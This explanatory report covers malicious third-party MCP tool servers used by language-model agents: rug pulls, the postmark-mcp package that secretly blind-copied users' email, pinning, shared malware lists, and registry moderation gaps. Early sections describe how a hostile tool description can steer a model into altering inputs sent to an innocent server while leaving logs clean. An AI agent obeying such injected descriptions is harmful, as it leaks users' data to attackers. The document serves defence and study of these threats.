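# Policing malicious third-party tool servers used by language model agents

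## Tool servers and who can act against a bad one

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering mail, searching a database or running code. The model only reads and writes text, so the agent does the rest through tool servers, which are programs that offer functions it can call. Third parties write most of them. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) traced 368,754 listings in 17 online catalogues to 124,267 distinct projects. A November 2026 census in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) collected 332,130 internet addresses for servers that run remotely.

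Some tool servers steal from the people who use them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that tool servers have no gatekeeper like a phone's app store, which reviews apps before release and can withdraw them later. The parties best placed to notice a bad server often cannot remove it, and which of them can help depends on where the server runs and how it became malicious.

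### How a tool call works

In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a user asks an agent about the weather in San Francisco. The user talks to a client, which is the agent application, such as Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor or Cline. (The documentation calls the application a "host" and uses "client" for the component that holds each connection, but people usually call the application the client.) The client has a weather server in its settings and asks that server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it accepts.

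The client merges the tool lists from all its connected servers and passes them to the model with the user's question. The model reads the descriptions, picks the tool named weather_current, and fills in San Francisco and imperial units as the inputs. The client then sends the call to the server. The server runs its code and returns the weather as text, which the client adds to the conversation so the model can use it in an answer.

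The client in this exchange sees only the inputs it sends and the result it gets back, which matters for policing. If a server answers correctly but also copies the inputs to a stranger, the client can't distinguish it by its results from a server that only answers.

The other is the tool description, which is free text written by the server's author. The protocol does not check it, but the model uses it to choose tools, so a hostile author can do damage through the description as well as the code. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this on Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. In most of the combinations of client and model they tried, a hostile description on one server changed what the model sent to a different, innocent server, such as the recipient of an email. The hostile tool itself never ran, so a log of calls would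 show only the call to the innocent server, which makes it hard to catch the bad server from the log. They repeated each test only five times, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the inputs before sending them and keep a log. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 client applications with public code on GitHub. About 91% logged at least part of what happened and 77% let users switch servers or tools off, but only 37% held a call until the user approved it. In the rest, the model could call any enabled tool without approval.

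### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine. Each time the client starts, it launches the server by running a command stored in its settings. The server has the same privileges as the client, usually those of the user, so it can read documents and saved keys and send them over the network. Its code starts running at launch, before the model has called any tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call comes too late to stop it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore require any client with one-click installation to show the user the exact command before running it. They also recommend running the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files or the network.

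A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client's settings contain only its internet address. The server receives whatever the model puts into the inputs, and often an access token for an account such as a mailbox. The operator may be able to use that token even while the agent is switched off. The server cannot open files on the user's disk directly, but its descriptions or results can lead the model to read a file with another tool and send the server the contents.

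Local and remote servers differ just as much in what an investigator can inspect. A local server's code is usually public, and a copy remains on the user's disk as evidence. Only a remote server's operator can see the code it runs. Outsiders can at best read its tool descriptions, and many servers require a login even for that. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses and reached 76 servers, 63 of which required a login to view their tool lists. Most of those 63 were on a single hosting service, Smithery, which imposes the login itself; 10 of the 20 reachable servers hosted elsewhere also required one. The exact share therefore means little, but login requirements do hinder outside investigators, even though they protect users in other ways.

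An honest operator can stop a remote server for everyone by switching it off, but a local server may have thousands of copies that nobody can recall.

### Three kinds of bad server

Some servers are malicious from the start. The author writes the program to steal, gives it an appealing name or one close to a well-known company's, and posts it with setup lines for users to copy. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), notes that MCP has no mandatory way to prove who is behind a server. Users therefore can't tell from the name who published it. Review before publication is most likely to catch this kind of server because the harmful part is already there to find, at least if the code is public. But Zhao and colleagues built test servers of this kind and found the existing scanners inadequate.

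Other servers turn malicious in an update, which security researchers call a rug pull. An initial review finds nothing because the server is not yet malicious. Many local servers are set to fetch the newest version at every launch, so users get the malicious version without doing anything. The operator of a remote server can change its code or tool descriptions at any time without publishing a new version. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients do not ask for approval again when a description changes.

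Public records show little of this. The MCP project runs a directory called the Official MCP Registry, which holds descriptions of servers for other directories to copy. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so changes to them don't appear there.

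Outsiders can also break into honest servers, and Li and Gao found several ways they could do it. On the directory mcp.so, nine of 5,659 setup examples contained the owner's access token for GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have rewritten the owner's server. Another 212 listings across four directories pointed to GitHub accounts that no longer existed and whose names a stranger could register. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

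A break-in and a rug pull look alike to users, since in both cases a trusted source starts shipping harmful code, but they call for different responses. After a break-in, an honest operator can shut the intruder out, restore the clean version and warn users, probably faster than anyone else could. In a rug pull, the author is the attacker, so asking the author for help won't work.

A server that does its job honestly but has a security flaw belongs in none of these groups. Its code contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as a network port open to anyone without a password, but nobody has yet done so. Flaws turn up far more often than signs of malice. Li and Gao's scanner identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and estimated, after allowing for false alarms, that about 7.6% had a serious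 weakness, but found none with overt hidden instructions in its descriptions. Both scans are better evidence about flaws than about theft, since well-disguised malice would escape them. Removing every seriously flawed server in Kraishan's sample would take away roughly 1,100 honest programs, most of which need only a repair. The Official MCP Registry likewise removes malware but leaves flawed servers up.

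### Who can see and remove what

Seven parties can act against a bad server. A package registry, such as npm or PyPI, hosts and distributes program code. A code host, such as GitHub, holds the source code that developers build from. A directory lists servers so that users or clients can find them, and it may hold only descriptions and links.

| Party | What it can see | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
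| Package registry | The code of every version it distributes, and the publishing account | A version, the whole package or the account; no installed copies |
| Code host | Public source code, its history and the accounts behind it | The repository or the account; no packages or copies held elsewhere |
| Directory | The listing; also the code or the traffic, if it hosts the server | Its own listing; also the running server, if it hosts it |
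| Client maker | Tool descriptions, inputs and results, if the client runs on the maker's machines or reports back | A server's access to its own client; listings in its own directory |
| Server operator | Every request to a remote server; normally nothing from local copies | A remote server, a bad release, or tokens that it issued |
| User's organisation | Its own machines, network traffic, logs and accounts | Installed copies, network access and its own credentials |
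| Outside researcher | Public code and listings, and remote tool lists that need no login | Nothing; a researcher can only report or publish |

Directories are among the weakest parties in the table, although policing servers might seem to be their job. Li and Gao found that 99% of the servers in the four link-only directories they studied were in public GitHub repositories. For those servers, the directory controls only the listing, while GitHub controls the repository. Directories also do not always keep their listings current, and 1,379 of them led to servers that no longer existed. A directory that also hosts servers, as Smithery does, has much more power over them.

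Client makers are closest to the tool calls, but how much they see depends on where the client runs. A program on the user's laptop can keep its logs there and send nothing to the maker. Users also control the switches that Majeed and colleagues counted, and can use one to turn off a server for themselves. To block that server for everybody, a maker needs a way to send the decision to every installed client. Some makers also run their own server directories, and Anthropic reserves the right in its terms to remove a server from its directory.

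An outside researcher has to persuade at least one organization, and usually more, to act against a malicious server. The Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone who finds a malicious server in the Official MCP Registry should report it to both the package registry that distributes the code and the MCP project.

### What each kind of removal leaves behind

Suppose a company's analysts install a local server to query the sales database, then discover that it sends the database password to a stranger. One of them complains to the directory where they found the server, and the directory delists it, meaning that it removes the server from its listings. New users will no longer find it there, but the package is still on npm and the analysts' copies keep running. Other directories may still list it too; Tang and colleagues found that each project has about three listings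 on average. When the Official MCP Registry removes a server, it normally marks the entry as deleted and keeps the description readable, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. Other directories may then drop their copies of the entry, but they are not obliged to.

If npm deletes the package, nobody can install it from there, and a client that downloads it again at each start may fail to launch it. An analyst who installed it permanently, or built it from the source on GitHub, still has a working copy. Deletion also does little against a remote server, because its code runs on the operator's machines whether or not a registry holds a package for it.

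A client blocks a server by refusing to start or call it, even if the user has already installed it. Blocking is the only measure here that a distant company could use to stop the analysts' copies. But a block covers only one client, and another client on the same laptop may also be set up to use the server. If the server's code installed another program when it first launched, that program can run without the client. A block by name is also easy to evade, since server names aren't guaranteed to be unique or permanent.

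Meanwhile, the stranger still has the password and can use it from another machine without the tool server. The company can stop this only by revoking the credentials, which means changing the password or having the service that issued a key cancel it. But revocation leaves the server running, and if the analysts put the new password into the same settings, the server will send that to the stranger too. So they should remove or block the server first and change the password immediately afterwards. People may put this off when one credential opens many things because, as the *Security Best Practices* warn, cancelling a broad token interrupts all the work that depends on it. No measure can recover data that the stranger has already copied.

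Pinning, which comes earlier, means fixing a server to one approved version or tool description, so that the client refuses any change or asks the user to approve it. Kraishan recommends that clients record the package's digital fingerprint and the remote host at first use, and alert the user when either changes. MCP has a notice for changed tool lists, but the server sends it, so a hostile operator can leave it out. To pin descriptions, a client has to save the old list and compare it with the new one.

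A pin protects against bad updates, whether they come from the author or an intruder. If the server was malicious from the start, the pin keeps the malicious version in place. It can also delay a legitimate server's security fixes until someone approves them. Pins are weakest for remote servers, where the operator can change the code without changing the address or any of the descriptions.

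## The postmark-mcp package, which copied users' email to its author

Companies use Postmark, an email delivery service, to send messages such as receipts and password resets. Its parent company, ActiveCampaign, keeps a tool server named postmark-mcp on GitHub, which lets an agent send mail through a customer's Postmark account. By September 2025 Postmark had not published this server on npm, so someone outside the company was able to take the name there.

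### Ten days on npm

On 15 September 2025 an npm account named phanpak published version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). The package was a working copy of ActiveCampaign's local server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies the author named in the code as a Postmark employee who created the real project, so a user who looked up that name would have found someone at the right company.

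The Hacker News dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, and Snyk dates 1.0.18, the last release it noted, to the same day. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent blind copies of outgoing email (copies that the other recipients can't see) to an address at giftshop.club. The domain probably belonged to the developer.

Snyk printed the full code of version 1.0.18. The server has one tool for ordinary messages and another for templated messages, and only the first added the hidden recipient. It passed the message to Postmark with the user's own access token, and Postmark's servers sent both copies. The tool then returned a confirmation to the model with the message number, the visible recipient and the subject, so a client's log of tool calls would not show the hidden copy. Snyk found no other notable change from version 1.0.15. The tool descriptions had stayed the same, so a client that pinned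 them would have raised no alarm. The server still reported its own version as 1.0.0, so a client could not rely on that number either.

Koi, which sells software that screens packages before employees can install them, discovered the problem when its monitoring flagged version 1.0.16 for a change in behaviour. Its researchers then read the code and found the added line. They wrote to the developer and got no answer, but the package soon disappeared from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. Contacting the developer first gave a suspect the chance to destroy evidence, but Idan Dardikman, who wrote Koi's report, told Infosecurity Magazine that the company had already saved what it needed.

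Koi says that the developer deleted the package, and that Koi also reported it to npm. Snyk found the package missing on 25 September and presumed only that someone had removed it after it was detected. Under npm's rules, the owner of a package more than 72 hours old can delete it only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has a single owner and has no other npm packages depending on it. Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week. Koi's download figure and its claim that the developer deleted the package can both be right if almost all the downloads came in the first few days.

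The package was harmless for only about two days, which suggests that the developer planned the theft before uploading anything. Koi, however, presented the case as a warning about tools that work as expected for months before becoming malicious. A code review on 15 September would have found nothing wrong, but checking whether phanpak had any connection with Postmark could have exposed the package that day.

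### What deletion left running

Postmark said publicly that it had not made or authorised the package. It told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. It also gave an address for reporting other impostors.

Postmark could not take the package off npm and could only complain. A copyright complaint would have been weak because ActiveCampaign had released the original under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and republish it. A complaint about the use of Postmark's name would have been stronger. Other people's packages also use the name. Pkg Stats' *@iflow-mcp/postmark-mcp* shows a copy under another npm account that describes itself as the "Official Postmark MCP server". Nothing suggests that this copy steals mail.

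After the deletion, installed copies kept adding the hidden recipient until users uninstalled the server. Nobody could recall those copies, and the package's npm page, where users might have looked for a warning, was gone, so they had to hear the news some other way. Snyk also advised them to consider removing anything else by phanpak, who had 31 other packages on npm.

Postmark had an advantage over npm because every hidden copy passed through its servers. It could presumably have searched its records for the giftshop.club address, warned the affected customers, and refused to deliver mail there. It could also have cancelled those customers' access tokens, though this would have stopped their legitimate mail too. Its statement mentions none of these steps. The user's own network was a worse place to intervene. Snyk recommended blocking connections to giftshop.club, but the machine running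 the server contacted Postmark, as it would for any email, and never needed to contact that domain.

### How much email the developer received

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, guessed that 20% of them were in active use, and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gave 300. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the server. Koi called the result a guess, and no input other than the download count was based on a measurement.

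The first input is also doubtful. Koi reported 1,500 downloads "every single week", but the package was on npm for ten days at most, and The Hacker News puts its total downloads at 1,643. The weekly figure is therefore nearly the package's total. If the developer did delete it under npm's ordinary rule, it had fewer than 300 downloads in its last week, so more than 1,300 came in about the first three days, while phanpak was still uploading new versions.

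Many of those early downloads may have been automated. npm explained in *numeric precision matters* (2014) that it counts every copy it sends out, including those sent to build systems, mirrors and robots that fetch every package for analysis. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how attackers have since exploited this by publishing many harmless versions, each of which sets off another round of automatic downloads. It is unknown whether phanpak meant to do this, but publishing many versions would have the same effect either way. If the account published all 19 versions from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, the total comes to about 86 downloads per version, which fewer than a hundred robots could have produced by each fetching every release.

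Real users can also inflate the download count, since one person's client may download a package repeatedly. An organisation that installed the package had no email copied if it stayed on version 1.0.15 or sent only template messages. Koi's estimate is probably too high, though nobody has published figures showing by how much. If 15 organisations rather than 300 used the malicious version and each sent the same 10 to 50 emails a day, the total would be 150 to 750. That would still be serious for those 15, because a single password-reset message can give a stranger access to an account.

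### Shared lists of malicious packages

OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware, published an entry on the package at 04:14 UTC on 26 September, the morning after Koi's report. The entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), came from Google's open-source security team and marks every version from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious. By then nobody could install the package from npm, so the entry was useful mainly for finding copies already in use.

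OSV stands for Open Source Vulnerability, which is also the name of the standard format for its entries. The malware entries come from malicious-packages, a public GitHub repository that belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) announced the repository in October 2023 and invited anyone to add, correct or dispute a report. OpenSSF said it created the collection because no comprehensive database of malicious packages existed.

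OpenSSF's *How to contribute* sets out three ways to submit reports. An individual can propose a single report through GitHub, and an organisation can send a batch. An organisation that finds malware constantly can instead give OpenSSF access to a store of reports, which a program imports at regular intervals. OpenSSF asks that these automated feeds have a low rate of false alarms. Much of the volume comes from large companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counted 188,550 malicious packages that its Amazon Inspector service had identified by 13 May 2026, all but 12 of them on npm.

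Each entry covers one package and gives an identifier that begins with MAL, the package's registry and name, the affected versions, a description from each source and a record of where each report came from. The version field lets a program block a legitimate package's bad releases without blocking its clean ones. For example, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) concerns the tool server of Postman, a maker of developer software with no connection to Postmark. A report on 24 November 2025 listed versions 2.4.10 and 2.4.11, and Google's team added 2.4.12 within eight hours.

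The list is read mostly by programs. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which a program sends OSV a package's name and registry, plus the version if known, and gets back any matching entries. The free tool OSV-Scanner does this for every package in a project, and a client can make the same query before it starts a tool server. GitHub copies the list into its own advisory database, as GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains, and its Dependabot service alerts projects that depend on a listed package if they have switched the alerts on.

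These checks can easily miss a tool server. They usually examine a software project's declared dependencies, but a user may start a server from a line in the client's settings, outside any project. Snyk says its dependency scan would find postmark-mcp if a project used it as a dependency. It recommends a separate scanner for servers in a client's settings.

A list also helps only after somebody has found the malware. Douglas reports that OSV classifies most malicious packages within three days, and he recommends an npm setting that blocks any release younger than a chosen age. A three-day wait would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because OSV listed version 1.0.16 nine days after its release. A seven-day wait would have let it through on 24 September, the day before Koi's report.

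GitHub publishes malware advisories without a person reading them first, since a package may be stealing passwords in the meantime, but publishing faster means checking less. An example of the danger came early on 26 May 2026, when OSV's importer took in a report from Amazon Inspector that a release of FastAPI, a very widely used Python package, was malicious. The evidence in OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) was that the release had added an optional dependency, fastar, which the documentation didn't mention and whose name looked like an imitation of FastAPI's. OSV withdrew the entry about seven hours later.

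It was one of 157 false reports that OSV withdrew that day, according to Gooding in *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*. daily.dev's summary of the incident says that the packages included numerous MCP servers and that no person had validated the reports. Before OSV withdrew them, the reports had spread to security scanners and automated build systems, and some maintainers had to prove that their software was clean. A false report can damage a small tool server as much as a delisting can.

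GitHub built its importer to limit such errors. If one import contains more new advisories than a set maximum, the importer publishes none of them and alerts the staff. Each advisory also links to the upstream change it came from, and staff can undo a whole batch at once. The maximum protects against many false reports arriving together, but it would not stop a single false report about a tool server.

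### Pinning, and what a pin leaves open

A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would never have run the added line. Pins work well on npm because npm does not let anyone change a published version or reuse its number, so the developer had to release the line under a new one. Drawing on the case, the security firm Bishop Fox advised organisations to pin their servers and review the code again before updating. Docker similarly ties each entry in its catalogue of tool servers to one exact state of the source code. AI reviewers examine every proposed change to these pins, and people make the final judgement.

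Tool servers usually depend on other packages. The postmark-mcp code depended on five, including the MCP project's own development kit, and accepted any later release of each within the same major version. Pinning only postmark-mcp to a fixed version would still have let those five packages and their own dependencies change.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. He studied an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, where AI assistants started their tool servers with uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. Although every server's entry in the settings named an exact version or an exact state of the source code, and the settings did not change, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version,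 including the one that handled encryption.

The cause was how uvx installed the server. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package it needs. But uvx instead used the looser list of declared dependencies, so it picked versions again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Most launches reused a stored build. One server started 162 times in a week, but the store held only 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

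Lagermann recorded only ordinary updates, but someone could hijack one of the dependencies, and a rebuild could fetch the bad release before its maintainers withdraw it, which can take minutes or hours. If a hijacked release stays up for three hours, a machine that rebuilds every two days at random times has about a one in sixteen chance of fetching it. Across thousands of workstations, some would almost certainly fetch it. The damage could also be large. In one week the servers on Corelight's workstation connected more than 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems, and code in any dependency would have run with the same access.

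The problem extends beyond that one workstation. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and for 23 of them the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each new installation or build. The sample is too small and too hand-picked to give a rate for all tool servers. The same mechanism caused an unrelated failure in August 2025, when a server for the Lean proof assistant stopped working for users. Its developer explained on Lean Zulip (2025), the project's forum, that uvx had been updating the server's dependencies automatically, and fixed the problem by requiring one exact version of the MCP development kit.

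Corelight then tested a stricter method on five servers. It pinned each one to an exact state of the source code, installed it once from a lock file with fingerprints, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and their packages matched the original list every time. Lagermann told the maintainers or distributors of the 23 servers about the problem. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for it, and another vendor is repackaging its server.

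Freezing a server keeps out fixes as well as attacks. When Corelight froze one of the five, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Freezing makes such checks more reliable, because the lock file records exactly what will run, and a tool such as OSV-Scanner can compare it with the public list of known flaws. If a server rebuilds itself every two days, the code that starts in the morning may differ from the code checked the night before.

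## The Official MCP Registry and the marketplaces

Pins and nightly checks protect people who have already chosen a server. Many users choose one from a directory. Some directories, often called marketplaces, copy their entries from the Official MCP Registry, which the MCP project opened as a preview on 8 September 2025. The registry stores each server's name and description, the location of its package or its remote address, and the settings a client needs to start it, but no code.

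According to Model Context Protocol's overview of the Official MCP Registry, clients should not read the registry directly. Other directories copy its entries, rate them, check their security or select among them, and pass the results on to clients. A local server may therefore go through a package registry, the Official MCP Registry and another directory before anyone installs it, and the staff of each can assume that one of the others has checked the code.

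### What the registry checks and removes

A publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain at the start of the server's name, as in io.github.username/server or com.example/server, where the domain is written backwards. Publishers do this by logging in to the GitHub account or, for a domain, by adding a DNS record or answering a test through the domain's website.

The publisher must also show that the package belongs with the name, and GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains how. The publisher adds the registry name to the settings file of an npm package, the README (the introductory text that comes with the code) of a PyPI package, or a label on a container image. Strangers can't edit the package, so they can't attach it to a name of their own.

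Until May 2026, this check had a flaw that affected container images. The registry fetched each image's label from the service that stored the image, but if that service refused because it had received too many requests, the registry accepted the entry without checking the label. For every other package type, a failed lookup blocked the entry, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*. A publisher could have exploited the flaw to claim somebody else's image, but not to change the image's contents. The project fixed it in version 1.7.9.

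These checks would not have kept postmark-mcp out. The person behind the npm account phanpak could have opened a GitHub account, listed the package as io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp and passed, because the package and the name belonged to the same person. That person could not have used a name under Postmark's own domain. So the checks help users who know which domain to expect, but do little for those who read only the last part of the name.

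Domains can also change owners. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company OX Security describes a survey of 5,095 hostnames used by listed servers. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent that still used the old address. If the previous owner had published in the Official MCP Registry under that domain, the new owner could presumably publish updates there too, since the registry checks only who controls the domain at the time.

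Under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. The malware rule applies regardless of intent, so they would also have to remove a researcher's working demonstration. Spam includes the same server under several names, and servers that return only marketing text. The registry also limits each user to ten publications a day by default, according to Model Context Protocol's guide for maintainers, *Admin Operations*.

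The registry's maintainers leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate other servers, contain adult content or have security flaws. Banning servers with serious flaws would remove many that are not malicious, as Kraishan's scan showed. Directories that copy the registry's entries can be stricter, and the registry's format lets them attach the date of a security scan and the number of flaws it found.

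The project leaves code scanning to the package registries and downstream directories, and warns in its policy that users of the data "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". A maintainer explained the reasoning in a 2025 GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, arguing that npm, PyPI and the other services that host source code are responsible for withdrawing malicious code, because the registry hosts none. The maintainer called this view "perhaps naive / insufficient" and invited objections.

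Package registries can't scan remote servers' code because these servers need no package. That leaves all the scanning to the directories, which can't see the code either. Even if the operator has published source code on GitHub, the server may be running something else, as The Hacker News article points out. A scanner built to find malicious code may also miss a hostile tool description, even on a local server, because the description is ordinary text.

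### An abuse report, step by step

Suppose a user finds that a local server in the registry sends her calendar to a stranger. She follows Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* and complains to npm, which distributes the package. She also opens an issue (a public message to the developers) on the registry's GitHub page, with a title that begins "Abuse report:".

The complaint to npm matters more, because npm can stop new installations. If the server were remote and had no package, she could write to the company that hosts it instead of a package registry, although the official advice doesn't mention this.

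She can file a GitHub issue only if she knows that this route exists. If she found the server in another directory, she may never have heard of the Official MCP Registry, and the project's guidance for directories doesn't ask them to pass complaints on. The issue is also public, so the server's author can read it and start destroying evidence.

A maintainer then has to read the issue and decide whether the server is malware or merely flawed. The policy sets no deadline and warns that the project has limited capacity for active moderation. In October 2025 the maintainers were still asking whether a foundation might pay for someone to be on call, according to the Model Context Protocol's working group minutes (2025). A maintainer who agrees with the complaint manually runs a script that changes the server's status to "deleted".

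The entry then disappears from the registry's ordinary list, though anyone who asks for deleted entries can still read it. Maintainers erase the text only in extreme cases, such as when it is unlawful. An author can appeal the decision by opening another issue.

The "deleted" status has been harder to interpret since February 2026, when publishers became able to mark their own servers as deleted, for example after rebranding (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A directory that receives the status can't tell a retired server from a malicious one unless somebody has filled in an optional message of up to 500 characters. The guidance for directories still describes "deleted" as a typical sign that a server broke the rules.

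The change may also have weakened takedowns. Anyone with permission to publish under a server's name can switch it from "deleted" back to "active". The description makes no exception for servers that a maintainer deleted, so unless the code does, the calendar server's publisher could restore it. Model Context Protocol's launch announcement (2025) mentioned that maintainers could denylist entries, which might prevent this.

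Other directories then have to pick up the new status. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* advises them to fetch data about once an hour and to keep each server's status up to date. If a directory requests everything that has changed since its last fetch, the results include deleted servers. If it downloads the ordinary list instead, deleted servers are missing, and it has to compare the list with its own copy to find them. A directory that only adds new entries will keep the calendar server indefinitely, and even one that receives the new status is free to ignore it.

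A member of the team behind NuGet, a package registry for Microsoft's programming platform, had raised this problem in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. Most public registries can take down a bad package on their own, but the MCP Registry would also need every directory that copied it to remove the server, so a slow directory could delay an urgent removal. On 2 October 2025, the maintainers discussed ways to announce deletions, including a news feed. For the short term, they favoured letting directories ask for recent changes. They had no good answer for a server whose name was itself illegal, presumably because any announcement would repeat the name. One idea, which the minutes call "hacky", was to email a list of interested people if this happened.

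A directory that follows the guidance and checks every hour learns of a deletion after half an hour on average. That is short compared with the eight days that the malicious version of postmark-mcp had been out when Koi published its findings. Most of the delay probably comes from noticing a malicious server, reporting it and deciding whether to remove it. Directories that never act on deletions are a worse problem, because they keep listing the deleted servers indefinitely.

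Nothing in this chain affects the copy already on a user's machine, and it may not protect every new user either. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install deprecated servers because the names were in their training data. An agent that produces a package name from memory can install the package without consulting any directory, so its status there makes no difference. If npm has deleted the package, the installation fails, which is another reason to complain to npm first.

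### What the April 2026 charter promised

A working group of the MCP project runs the registry. Its charter, dated 8 April 2026, includes "moderation tooling, and community-driven flagging" in the group's scope, but none of the charter's seven work items covers either one. The closest is a system to sort and label GitHub issues automatically, which might help maintainers find abuse reports. The group planned it for the second quarter of 2026 but had nobody in charge of it.

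The charter's measures of success include 99.9% uptime and a list that contains most of the popular public servers. None concerns how fast the group answers an abuse report or how much malware it removes. The charter names only two leads and two members, who hold one half-hour working session a week. Earlier members from Anthropic and GitHub have moved to emeritus status.

Nothing in the project's documentation suggests that anyone has built a moderation or flagging tool since. Model Context Protocol's charter, as it stood in November 2026, described the same scope. Model Context Protocol's overview lists community reporting and AI-based spam detection as "under consideration". Publishers did gain the power to mark a server as deleted about six weeks before the charter, but it is for retiring their own servers. The official advice still directs reports to GitHub issues, so a user who wants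 someone else's server removed depends on a maintainer reading the report.

The group has also considered recording each server's tools in its entry. This could help detect rug pulls, since outsiders could compare the recorded tool descriptions with those the server later provides. But at the meeting of 2 October 2025, the maintainers doubted that it would be a complete security measure and thought it more useful for helping people find servers. A dishonest operator could submit a list of harmless tools and then serve different ones.

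### Two tests of the directories

The registry relies on others to check the code. To test whether directories check it, two groups submitted servers that a reviewer should have questioned.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, tested Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which together had more than 25,000 listings in June 2025. Their test server offered a single weather-lookup tool with an innocent name and description. Far down in the code, the tool called a function whose name was almost identical to a harmless one's near the top. The function did no damage, but an attacker could have put harmful code in its place. The README stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how.

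The researchers submitted the server's name and GitHub address to each directory. All three listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The researchers took the listings down after the study.

Song and colleagues conclude that the directories lack strict checks. Their best evidence is the README, which gave anyone who read it reason to reject or at least question the submission. The test is much weaker evidence about scanners, because the code did nothing harmful. A scanner that found no harmful code was correct, and so, in a narrow sense, was Glama's label. Scanners might have flagged a server that really stole data. The researchers could hardly have submitted one without putting users at risk, though they perhaps could have run the same scanners privately on working malware. They also submitted only one server, once to each directory, in 2025.

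The later test covered more directories but was reported in far less detail. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 15 April, is mainly about a weakness in the way MCP software starts local servers. As part of that work, OX submitted what it calls a "malicious trial balloon" to 11 directories, and nine accepted it. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine did no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission. This leaves one directory unexplained, which may have rejected the server for some other reason or never processed it.

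OX does not name the nine directories that accepted its server, describe the code it submitted, or report how long the listings stayed up or whether anyone complained about them. The phrase "trial balloon" suggests that the server was harmless, in which case some directories may have scanned it and found nothing to object to. If the Official MCP Registry was among the nine, accepting the server was consistent with its policy. OX sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but nine acceptances out of 11 would be hard to explain if most directories reviewed submissions carefully.

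GitHub's refusal shows that a directory can stop such a server, and the MCP project names GitHub's registry as one of those it relies on for closer moderation. It would help to know whether a scanner, a human reviewer or a rule that admits only chosen publishers stopped the submission, because these methods would differ greatly in how well they coped with thousands of submissions.

OX Security advises users to install servers only from official directories and gives GitHub's as an example. Readers could easily take this to mean the Official MCP Registry, whose maintainers promise almost no moderation.

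Neither of OX's accounts includes a response from a directory, and there is no sign in OX's later work that the directories changed their practice. In October 2026, Siman Tov Bustan reported in The Hacker News that a study of 15,465 servers listed in five registries had found "no guardrails and no review". About 2.3% of the study's 5,095 hostnames, mentioned earlier, no longer led anywhere (roughly 117), so the registries were evidently not removing dead entries promptly. But OX surveyed addresses this time and did not describe a new round of submissions. The article also doesn't name the five registries, so any that tightened their checks after April may not be among them.

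### Whether users can spot a bad server

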